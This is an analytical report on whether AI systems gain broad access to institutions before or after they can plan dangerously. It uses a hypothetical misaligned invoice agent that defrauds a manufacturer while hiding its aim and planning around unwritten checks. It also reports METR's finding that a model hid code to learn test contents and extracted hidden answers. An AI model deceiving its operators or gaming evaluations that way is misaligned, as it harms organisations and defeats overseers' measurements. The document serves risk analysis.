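# Whether AI systems gain broad access to institutions before or after they can plan dangerously

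## The question and the terms needed to state it

Companies that build artificial intelligence are training models that can carry out longer and more complicated plans. At the same time, they and their customers are giving AI systems access to more of the files, mailboxes and payment systems that organisations run on. To do serious harm inside an organisation, an AI system working against the wishes of the people around it would need skill at planning. It would also need access to learn how the organisation really works, since much of that is not in any public source. Whether AI systems will gain the planning skill or the access first is an open question. The order affects what the first harmful plans of such a system would look like and whether anyone would notice them.

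Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI system to match invoices against deliveries. The system has developed an aim that its operators would reject and that requires money, and it can plan well enough to run a fraud over several weeks. It registers a fictitious supplier, bills small sums for a month so that the name becomes familiar, and then submits one large invoice. It does not know that a clerk in the treasury office phones the supplier before any large transfer, using a number she looks up herself. No written rule requires these calls. When she phones, no one answers, and the company starts asking who set up the account. If the system had spent the previous year reading the treasury office's messages, it would probably have learned about the calls and could have submitted the large invoice while she was on holiday.

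The case is hypothetical, but the permission it depends on is fairly ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives "initiating financial transactions" as an example of what an organisation might authorise an AI system to do.

### The terms

A *model* is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question or a document, into an output. A *system* joins one or more models to other components, such as a chat window or a company database. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their direct effects on their surroundings and on whatever they connect to. The manufacturer's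 invoice system is an agent. If the same model only answered bookkeeping questions in a chat window, it would not be an agent and could not commit the fraud, even if it could describe one in detail.

An agent is *misaligned* if it pursues aims, malicious or not, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong aim in training and pursued it competently. Words like "aim" and "know" describe behaviour here and imply nothing about consciousness. The definition excludes cases where a criminal orders an AI system to steal, because a user intends the theft. The system's own ignorance also matters much less in those cases, because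 the criminal may already know about the clerk or have a relative in the treasury office.

*Deployment* means putting a system into operational use. *Deployment access* is what a system in use may read and do inside an organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access (the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world) from permissions (its authorisations to take specific actions). Both terms concern acting, but reading matters at least as much here, since the system would learn about the telephone calls by reading. An organisation can grant the two separately. For example, one agent may see every message in the finance department but have no authority to pay a bill, while another may pay bills from a queue and see nothing else.

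*Broad access* is deployment access that extends across many institutions, including sensitive ones, and is deep enough to show how they work. A system that knows a single manufacturer thoroughly has deep but narrow access. A careful organisation would grant only the access each task requires. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, and Casper and colleagues place it first among their ten principles for managing agents. Broad access could therefore result from many separate, modest grants without anyone deciding on the total.

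*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any release. The usual definition, from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, covers only systems available exclusively to their developer. This excludes a model that does safety-critical work inside its developer but is also sold to outside customers. Because of this omission, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define the category by the work a model does. They include any model that carries out privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure.

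The wider sense suits a question about access, because a developer's own agents can hold broad permissions even when customers cannot buy the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts a public chatbot, which cannot run code on the company's servers or alter its production systems, with an internal research system, which might do both.

A *knowledge gap* is something a plan depends on that the system does not know, such as who must approve a payment. Most of what a system does not know is not a gap, because none of its plans depend on it. Whether something is a gap also varies from plan to plan. If a clerk telephones to check payments above a certain sum, a fraud that stays below that sum does not depend on knowing about her.

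*Planning capability*, finally, is the ability to form, carry out and revise a long series of steps while allowing for how people will respond. The last condition matters because a task can demand long planning, such as writing a large program over a week, yet involve hardly anyone who might object, grow suspicious or call a supplier. A system may plan well in software but poorly with people, so a single grade of "weak" or "strong" is a simplification.

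### Four combinations and two routes

With that simplification in place, access and planning capability give four cases. The table fills them in with the invoice fraud.

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planning | The system can neither keep a fraud going for weeks nor find out how the company checks its payments. | The system handles messages that mention the clerk's calls, but it cannot hold a long scheme together. Any harm it does is short and clumsy. |
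| Strong planning | The system can run the scheme for weeks but has to guess at the checks. The clerk catches it. | The system can run the scheme and plan around the clerk. |

The world starts with narrow access and weak planning, roughly the position of a chatbot that could only answer what people typed into a web page. If AI keeps improving and organisations keep adopting it, the world ends with broad access and strong planning. The dispute is about which comes first. Access may broaden while planning stays weak, so that AI systems are sorting the mail in banks and ministries before any of them could sustain a scheme for a month. Or planning may strengthen while most institutions still keep AI away from important work. People can agree on the order without agreeing on dates, so someone who expects strong planning in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 may both think broad access will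 come first. Access and planning could also rise together, in which case the arguments for either order would hold only in part.

A misaligned system with broad access and weak planning also produces visible failures, because it has many chances to misbehave and little skill at hiding it. A series of embarrassing incidents therefore does not by itself show that dangerous planning came before broad access. To establish that, one would have to know whether the attempts failed because the system lacked a fact or because it executed them poorly.

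The question also assumes misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for AI systems to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The order of access and planning concerns only capabilities and opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is, and some consider it implausible. A reader who thinks harmful propensities will never arise, or that monitoring will always catch them, has little reason to care whether broad access or dangerous planning comes first.

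### What each order would imply

Two conditional claims give the order its importance.

If broad access comes first, the knowledge gaps close before any misaligned system can plan well enough to exploit what it has learned.

If planning capability comes first, early misaligned systems may act from ignorance, and some of their plans may fail where people can see them.

The argument for the access claim is that AI systems first work inside institutions for some years without being able to do much harm. Their logs, stored notes and perhaps their training data come to record how things are done, including who calls whom about a large transfer. Then a more capable model arrives that happens to be misaligned, and it can use this information from the start. Its first serious plan is therefore well informed, and people get no warning from earlier, ignorant attempts.

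Each step can fail. The agents may have seen only the invoices, not the treasury office's mail. The clerk's habit may have left no written trace. The company may delete its logs, or review every permission when it changes models. The claim holds only if access reveals the particular facts that harmful plans depend on, and the later system can still reach them.

The planning claim rests on different premises. One is that the system has no other way to learn about the company's checks, although it might find the procedures in a leaked document, ask the clerk how she works, or infer that any firm of that size checks large payments somehow. Another premise, which is more doubtful, is that the system goes ahead without this knowledge. A system that can plan and run a month-long fraud can presumably suspect a check it cannot see, and it could wait or plan first to get better access, which is why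 the claim is qualified with "may".

A failed harmful action serves as a warning only if it is a *visible failure*, meaning that people notice it, trace it to the AI and interpret it correctly. When the clerk's call goes unanswered, the manufacturer might blame a dishonest employee or a software error and keep using the system.

The two claims are independent of each other and of whether broad access or dangerous planning comes first. For example, even if access comes first, the first systems that can plan dangerously might not be well informed.

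### What "before" means

The dispute is hard to settle, partly because "before" leaves open where the thresholds for broad access and dangerous planning lie, which institution is meant, and whether one model or a succession of models has to pass both thresholds.

Neither access nor planning capability has a natural threshold, so somebody has to choose one for each, and the choice can decide which comes first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second target also requires economic deployment, but 69 years is still a surprisingly long gap between two events that most people would struggle to tell apart.

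The choice of threshold may matter less for planning than for access, because planning ability is growing so fast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. If the length of task that a model can complete grows at that pace, moving the bar from an eight-hour task to a forty-hour one adds a little over two doublings, or about nine months. Access doesn't grow at a comparably regular rate. "Half of all firms use some AI" and "agents read the finance department's mail at most large banks" could become true many years apart. If we pair the first of these with a demanding standard for planning, our definitions nearly guarantee that access comes first.

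The answer also varies with the institution. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it enters widely used products and workflows, and from the later point when society measurably changes. They point out that a forecaster who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right. Access also varies by sector. Reported use of AI in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though adoption has since risen above those figures.

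AI companies are at the far end of this range. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in its 2026 revision, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that their developers appear to have used internally before release. So AI systems may have gained broad access to an AI company before they could plan dangerously, while at the same date they may be able to plan dangerously long before they gain such access to a land registry. A system that had learned every approval procedure at its developer would still know nothing about the manufacturer's clerk. For any particular plan, what matters is which came first at the institution where the plan has to work.

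The remaining ambiguity, and the deepest, is whether the question concerns a single model or a series of models. For a single model the order is nearly fixed, because it gets most of its planning ability in training, before anyone connects it to an institution's systems, such as payroll. Broad access can come first only across a series, when an older, weaker model is granted permissions and a newer one takes them over. *Inherited access* means permissions that an organisation set up for one model and left in place for its replacement. The replacement can also inherit the earlier model's logs and notes.

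This could happen even if the older model was aligned, because a well-behaved model could leave its mailbox and notes to a misaligned successor. Pistillo and colleagues describe a worse possibility, which they call a misalignment cycle, where misaligned agents working on AI research influence the training of the next generation so that it is misaligned too. Harmful aims would then pass from one generation to the next along with the access.

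The term "line" also needs a definition. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, is a fine-tuned version of it, or is distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs). These training relationships help trace how abilities and behaviour pass from one model to another, but access can also pass between models that have no such relationship. For example, if the manufacturer switches AI suppliers, the new model may be unrelated to the old one and still receive the same login and message archive, including whatever the messages reveal about the clerk.

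## What broad deployment access is and how far it has gone

What a new model can reach through an inherited login depends on the login, which may give access to a queue of invoices or to ten years of an organisation's correspondence. Broad deployment access therefore has several parts, and an AI system can have a great deal of one and none of the others.

### Five dimensions

How broad an AI system's access is depends on how many institutions it works in, how sensitive they are, what it may read, what it may do, and whether it keeps what it learns from one session to the next.

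Institutions are counted by organisation, not by user, so a bank where forty thousand staff share one assistant counts once. The count also depends on whether it covers AI in general or one supplier's models. If a hundred thousand firms buy AI from five competing suppliers that share nothing, AI is used in all of those firms, but no single supplier's models are.

An institution's sensitivity depends on what someone could do with the knowledge or control it holds. A payments clearing house is more sensitive than a bakery chain. Sensitivity also varies between departments, so at the manufacturer in the invoice example, the treasury office is much more sensitive than the canteen.

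Reading access ranges from a single document pasted into a chat to a search across every mailbox. The kind of material probably matters more than the amount. The manufacturer's procedures manual might run to hundreds of pages without mentioning that the clerk telephones suppliers, while three of her messages could reveal it.

Permission to act also comes in degrees. A system may be allowed only to suggest actions, to prepare them for a person to approve, or to take them without asking. Permission to act can also widen what a system can read, because an agent that can run commands on a computer can usually open every file its user account can open, including files that the person who set it up didn't intend it to read.

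Whether an AI system keeps what it learns is the dimension of access that people most easily overlook. Ordinary use does not change a language model's parameters, so what it reads in one session is lost afterwards unless it is saved in notes or logs or, where the supplier's data-retention terms allow, used in later training. Storage matters less where a successor can read the same mail archive.

A system can rank high on one of these dimensions and low on another. For example, a hypothetical public chatbot could have a billion users but be unable to see any firm's records. A coding agent could have full rights, but only in one repository, which stores a program's source code and its change history. An assistant could read all of a ministry's mail but be unable to send any.

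| | Public chatbot | Coding agent | Ministry assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | None as such, though staff at very many use it | One | One |
| Sensitivity | Varies with whoever is typing | Depends on what the software controls | High |
| Reading | Whatever users type or paste | All the code and its history | All mail, formal and informal |
| Acting | Replies to the user | Changes, runs and deletes code | Writes summaries, sends nothing |
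| Keeping | Past chats, one user at a time | The repository itself, plus any notes | Nothing, unless someone gives it a store |

Some internal material does reach the chatbot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study of the US Census Bureau's business survey, found that document analysis was among the three most common things workers did with generative AI, at 47%. But a person chooses each document, and the chatbot cannot look for others itself.

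What the coding agent learns depends on the program it works on. If the repository holds the manufacturer's payment software, the agent can find the exact amount above which a payment needs a second signature, but it would find nothing about the clerk. It could also change that amount, so if the company deploys new code without much review, the coding agent is the most dangerous of these systems in the short run.

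The ministry's assistant can read and summarize mail but cannot pay, send or delete anything, so a security review that looked only at actions might approve it quickly. After a year of reading the ministry's mail, though, it would have seen which deputy signs when the minister is travelling and whose objections people tend to ignore. A plan against the ministry would depend on facts like these. The assistant can also influence what officials do by leaving something out of a summary they act on.

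None of the three has broad access. The closest case would be the ministry assistant deployed across hundreds of ministries, banks and hospitals, with every copy running on the same line of models and having somewhere to keep notes. The claim that early access closes knowledge gaps depends mostly on a system's ability to read information and keep it. Permission to act matters more once a system tries to carry out a plan.

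### Users and firms

People often measure the spread of AI by the number of users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. They report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

These numbers are almost useless for measuring access. A student who asks for help with an essay adds one to the count, as does a senior official who connects her mailbox. A chatbot could grow from 700 million users to a billion without gaining access to any more institutional records, and one administrator could give an agent a ministry's whole archive while barely changing the user count.

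Counting the organisations that use AI is a better measure. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million US businesses, split into six groups of 200,000. It surveys one group every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every twelve weeks for a year. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calls the survey the best source for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI. Only about one business in ten replied during the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added a supplement on AI, but that was still about 117,000 businesses.

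The Bureau has changed its question twice. From September 2023 it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of businesses said yes at the start and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", giving machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The reported rate rose to about 18%, and in manufacturing the new wording more than doubled it.

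The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the older wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. That makes sense for studying production, but it is almost backwards for studying access, because an assistant that drafts emails may well be able to read the mailbox, whereas a camera that checks welds on an assembly line collects no information about who approves payments. The broader question is more useful here, even though it also includes a lot of trivial use.

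On that broader question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share rose about twice as fast per month from July to October as it had over the previous eight months, but that covers only ten weeks of a series that varies by a percentage point or so between rounds.

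The wording changed again after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, noticed that from 19 October the Bureau was asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the older name was AI. The share answering yes fell to 24.2% in the first round and was 25.0% in the next. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in that first round, though nobody has shown that the new name was the cause. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose by about a point, to 28%, so the dip probably doesn't mean that firms were giving up AI.

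The overall figure of a quarter of businesses understates adoption among the institutions that matter most, because most businesses are small. By Allen's count, 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half the workforce. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, Willison's average for adoption over the six surveys to early October 2026 was 40.7%.

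Surveys that measure other things give much higher numbers. Allen compares the Census figure for the end of 2025, 18% of firms, with two others from November of that year. In a household survey, 41% of the workforce had used generative AI for work, though only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. In a survey of executives, firms that used AI accounted for 78% of employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was in active use at 69% of firms, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The payments company Ramp tracks what its customers buy, and 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for some AI product in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Benaich adds that a firm can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely use, and that a firm using free tools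 may not be counted.

Allen describes the 78% figure as a good upper bound on access to AI tools at work. That figure measures people's access to AI, while this report concerns AI systems' access to organisations, and one can change without the other. Measures of how much people use AI have the same weakness. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, but an agent with a standing connection to a mailbox can read it all week, even when nobody is actively using the agent.

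### Agents and their permissions

None of the figures so far distinguishes chatbots used in a browser from agents with their own login credentials, but the Census Bureau's supplement does show which parts of a firm use AI. Of the firms that use it, 57% reported using it in only one to three business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%), according to Bonney and colleagues. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. A misaligned system trying to create a fake supplier would learn more from working in sourcing than in marketing, so the typical pattern of adoption in early 2026 was not especially favourable to it.

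The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, at all levels of their organisations, from 4 May to 8 June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). It asked how far their organisations had got with AI agents, from no use through experimenting and piloting to scaling. It counted as agents only AI systems that take real actions and can plan and carry out several stages of a job on their own. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world output.

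Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The 40% is a share of 595 respondents, not of large companies, and some of those respondents will have known only part of what their employer was doing.

A rise of 13 points in a year is nonetheless the best evidence in these surveys that large organisations are moving beyond chatbots. Much of the rise may come from coding agents, the kind in the repository example, which 31% of respondents at the larger organisations said had reached the scaling phase. The figures for individual business functions are far lower. Across all industries and sizes of firm, the highest was for information technology, where only 12% of respondents said agents had reached the scaling phase.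 An organisation can also count as scaling agents if its agents only tell customers when a parcel will arrive.

Small firms show the same gap between using AI and integrating it deeply, in a more extreme form. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had gone through its training programme for small companies. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI. Only 18% of those users said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. The 86% figure is more than three times the Census rate for firms of any size below 50 employees, but the sample probably explains most of the difference, since people who enrol in a business course are not typical owners.

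The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of the owners who use AI use standalone chatbots, 54% use AI features built into software they already had, such as the bookkeeping program QuickBooks or Microsoft's office programs, and 18% use agents. The use of built-in features may matter more for access than the use of agents. An AI feature in a bookkeeping program runs from the start in the same software that holds the firm's accounts, and an update can add it without the owner thinking of that as giving an AI system access to anything. Around three quarters of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

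A proper measure of access would record which accounts an organisation's AI systems hold, what each account can open, and which actions need a person's approval. None of these surveys collects this information, and it would be hard to collect, since about a tenth of the businesses in the Census sample cannot say whether they use AI at all. Employees also adopt tools without telling anyone. Allen reports that early workplace surveys found a fair amount of AI use that neither managers nor the IT department had approved. Allen doubts that such use still distorts the adoption figures much, but considers it a substantive problem for organisations.

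The nearest substitute is a count of tools that other people have built for agents to use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined MCP servers. An MCP server is a connector that gives a model a set of tools, such as one for looking up an account balance and another for making a transfer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how researchers gathered 27,899 listings from three public sources and identified more than 1,000 finance servers. A language model, with people checking its work, sorted these servers into five levels of autonomy based on what they would let an agent do.

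Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly published servers fell into the two highest levels, at which an agent can carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. The share rose most sharply in the final month. AISI calls this an early sign of a shift towards giving AI systems wider powers to act in critical sectors such as finance.

That reading seems fair, but the data measure the supply of connectors and don't show whether any bank has installed them. AISI did not check publishers' claims about their tools, and some of the activity involved moving cryptocurrency, which an individual can do without going through an institution. A bank's own internal connections, which would matter most, would not appear in a public list. The period covered also ended well over a year ago, before much of the growth that McKinsey's respondents describe.

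### Government, finance and defence

AI use varies widely between sectors, and some sensitive ones are above the average. Allen reports that at the end of 2025 about 33% of US firms in professional services (which include law and accounting) and 30% in finance used AI, compared with 18% overall. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share among very large firms in information, professional services and finance had reached 50% to 60% around the turn of the year. Health care's rate was 27.6% in early October 2026, slightly above the national rate, but Kent Applied's breakdown shows that nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

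So most very large financial firms in the United States probably use AI for something, and many of their staff use it too. In the household survey that Allen cites, 63% of finance workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025. Broad access might already exist if it only required most large banks to use AI in some form, but the definition here also requires access deep enough to show how an institution works. Neither the Census figures nor the household survey distinguishes a bank whose analysts use AI to summarise news articles from one whose AI agents read the treasury office's messages.

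There are even fewer public figures for government. The Census Bureau samples businesses, which excludes ministries, courts and tax offices. McKinsey's survey included people in the public and social sector, 71 of whom answered a question about building software in-house, but its breakdown of agent use by industry omits that sector. The data on the US government comes mostly from inventories of AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor*, an opinion article in FedScoop.

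A ninefold rise in inventory entries in a year doesn't show how much access AI systems have gained, because an inventory counts a chatbot that rewrites press releases the same as a system that reads every benefits claim. FedScoop's article also describes how the State Department put its own chatbot on an employee homepage, and one employee still asked whether staff were allowed to use it. A count of AI deployments would include that chatbot regardless of how much of the department's work it handled.

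Defence is the largest gap in the public evidence. The Census sample can include weapons makers, counted like any other manufacturer, but none of the business surveys described here cover armed forces or intelligence agencies. Secrecy would tend to hide the deepest deployments most thoroughly, so the lack of public evidence for deep access in defence is weak evidence that it is absent. The same is largely true of central banks and payments networks, which have good reasons not to publish what their AI agents can access.

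Even a complete survey of permissions would not show which supplier is behind each deployment. The Census Bureau and McKinsey ask about AI in general, but what a successor model could inherit depends on which supplier's system holds the login and where the notes are stored. Twenty ministries would produce the same adoption figure whether each had a separate assistant that kept no notes past the end of the day or all of them fed one archive.

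## When planning capability becomes dangerous and how it is measured

Surveys of AI adoption measure something close to access, though they miss most of the detail. The best-known measurements of planning track the length of the software tasks an AI system can finish, which leaves out much of what would make a plan dangerous.

### The parts of strategic planning

The invoice fraud at the manufacturer would require at least six abilities. The system has to keep a long series of steps in order, because the large invoice only works after a month of small ones. It has to recover from surprises, such as a purchasing officer returning the registration form because a tax number is missing. It has to predict how people will react, for example that staff will look less closely at a familiar supplier's name. It has to know its own situation, including whether anyone reads its logs and whether its notes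 will still exist next week. It has to judge what it does not know. And it has to hide its aim by doing its ordinary invoice work well and leaving no record of its purpose where someone might read it.

Keeping steps in order and recovering from surprises help with almost any project. An agent with only these two abilities could do damage, for example by deleting the wrong database, but it couldn't deal with people who tried to stop it. A plan against people's wishes becomes much more dangerous when the system can also predict their reactions and hide what it is doing, because otherwise they are likely to step in early. Knowing its own situation mostly helps the system hide its actions, because it can't do so reliably if it can't tell which ones leave a trace.

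A system's ability to judge what it does not know matters most to whether it gains broad access before or after it can plan dangerously. An otherwise skilled system that assumes the written payment rules are complete will submit the large invoice, and the clerk's phone call will expose it. If the system suspects an unwritten check, it can look for it, wait, or choose a plan that does not depend on it.

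The length of a task is a poor guide to its danger. The fraud runs for more than a month, but registering a supplier and writing half a dozen invoices might take a skilled person only about a day of work. If length were the only obstacle, the best models of early 2026 could probably have carried it out.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has found a similar split between how agents perform on long tasks and on strategic ones. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, draws on six benchmarks, AI companies' accounts of their own use of agents, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Where progress is easy to verify, as in optimising a program or looking for security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges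 that required strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to model adversaries. This is the most direct public evidence on the strategic parts of planning, but it is an overall judgment, so it can't be plotted against time or extrapolated.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR plots the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In a blog post of the same title, METR (2025) argued that task length is a helpful measure because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

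The procedure starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a success criterion that a program can check. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, the original 170 tasks included 66 single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of roughly one minute to 30 hours, and only seven AI research tasks of at least eight hours. METR has since enlarged the set.

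METR then times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long (an ordinary average would give five). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own trial runs.

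Next, METR turns the model into an agent by adding a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. After adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all. METR then uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent cheated.

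Finally METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR also reads off the 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which the same curve predicts success four times in five.

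The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can run on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone therefore can't show whether an agent would nearly always manage a particular scheme of that length or never manage it.

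### From half a minute to sixteen hours

The table's early figures come from the newsletter Understanding AI. The recent ones come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page whose author reports copying them from METR's data file in October 2026. The last row is METR's lower bound for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
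| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

GPT-5's estimate is higher here than in METR's first measurement because the larger task set raised it by 55%, according to METR (2026). The larger set also lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4, which made the trend steeper.

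The recent values are very uncertain. Metavert gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because METR has too few long tasks, so once a model succeeds at most of them, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to one half.

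The 80% column matters for covert plans because a failed fraud may lead to an investigation, whereas a coding agent that fails can often run the program again. A system that cared about being caught would therefore want much better odds than one in two. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and with the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives a horizon of roughly 18 minutes at 90% success (this is calculated, not measured). Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. That difference may not mean much, because it comes from three months of noisy data and METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over the long run.

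METR also warns against treating the time horizon as a measure of work in general. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Most jobs involve other people and have no success criterion that a program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a model with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of minutes in some other kind of work.

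METR also cautions that its tasks are self-contained, which bears directly on access. Neither the agent nor the hired professional needs to know anything about a particular organisation, and METR compares the result to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do, rather than someone who already knows the project. This makes the test fair, but it also removes almost all knowledge gaps, so an agent doesn't fail a task because the instructions left out a clerk.

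Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such runs as failures, counts them as successes or leaves them out. The three resulting figures are incompatible, and none is obviously right.

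The cheating is some evidence about planning, because an agent that uses a submission to find out what a hidden test contains has noticed that it lacks a fact and found a way to get it. An agent at the manufacturer could do the equivalent by sending a small invoice to see who reacts. But these are only the attempts that METR detected, so they don't show how well the model can hide what it does. METR adds that the prompts in an evaluation can affect how often a model cheats.

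### Results since October 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is a central estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026, after its researchers studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October.

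A narrower measurement supports the estimate. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considers that number very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight.

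Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

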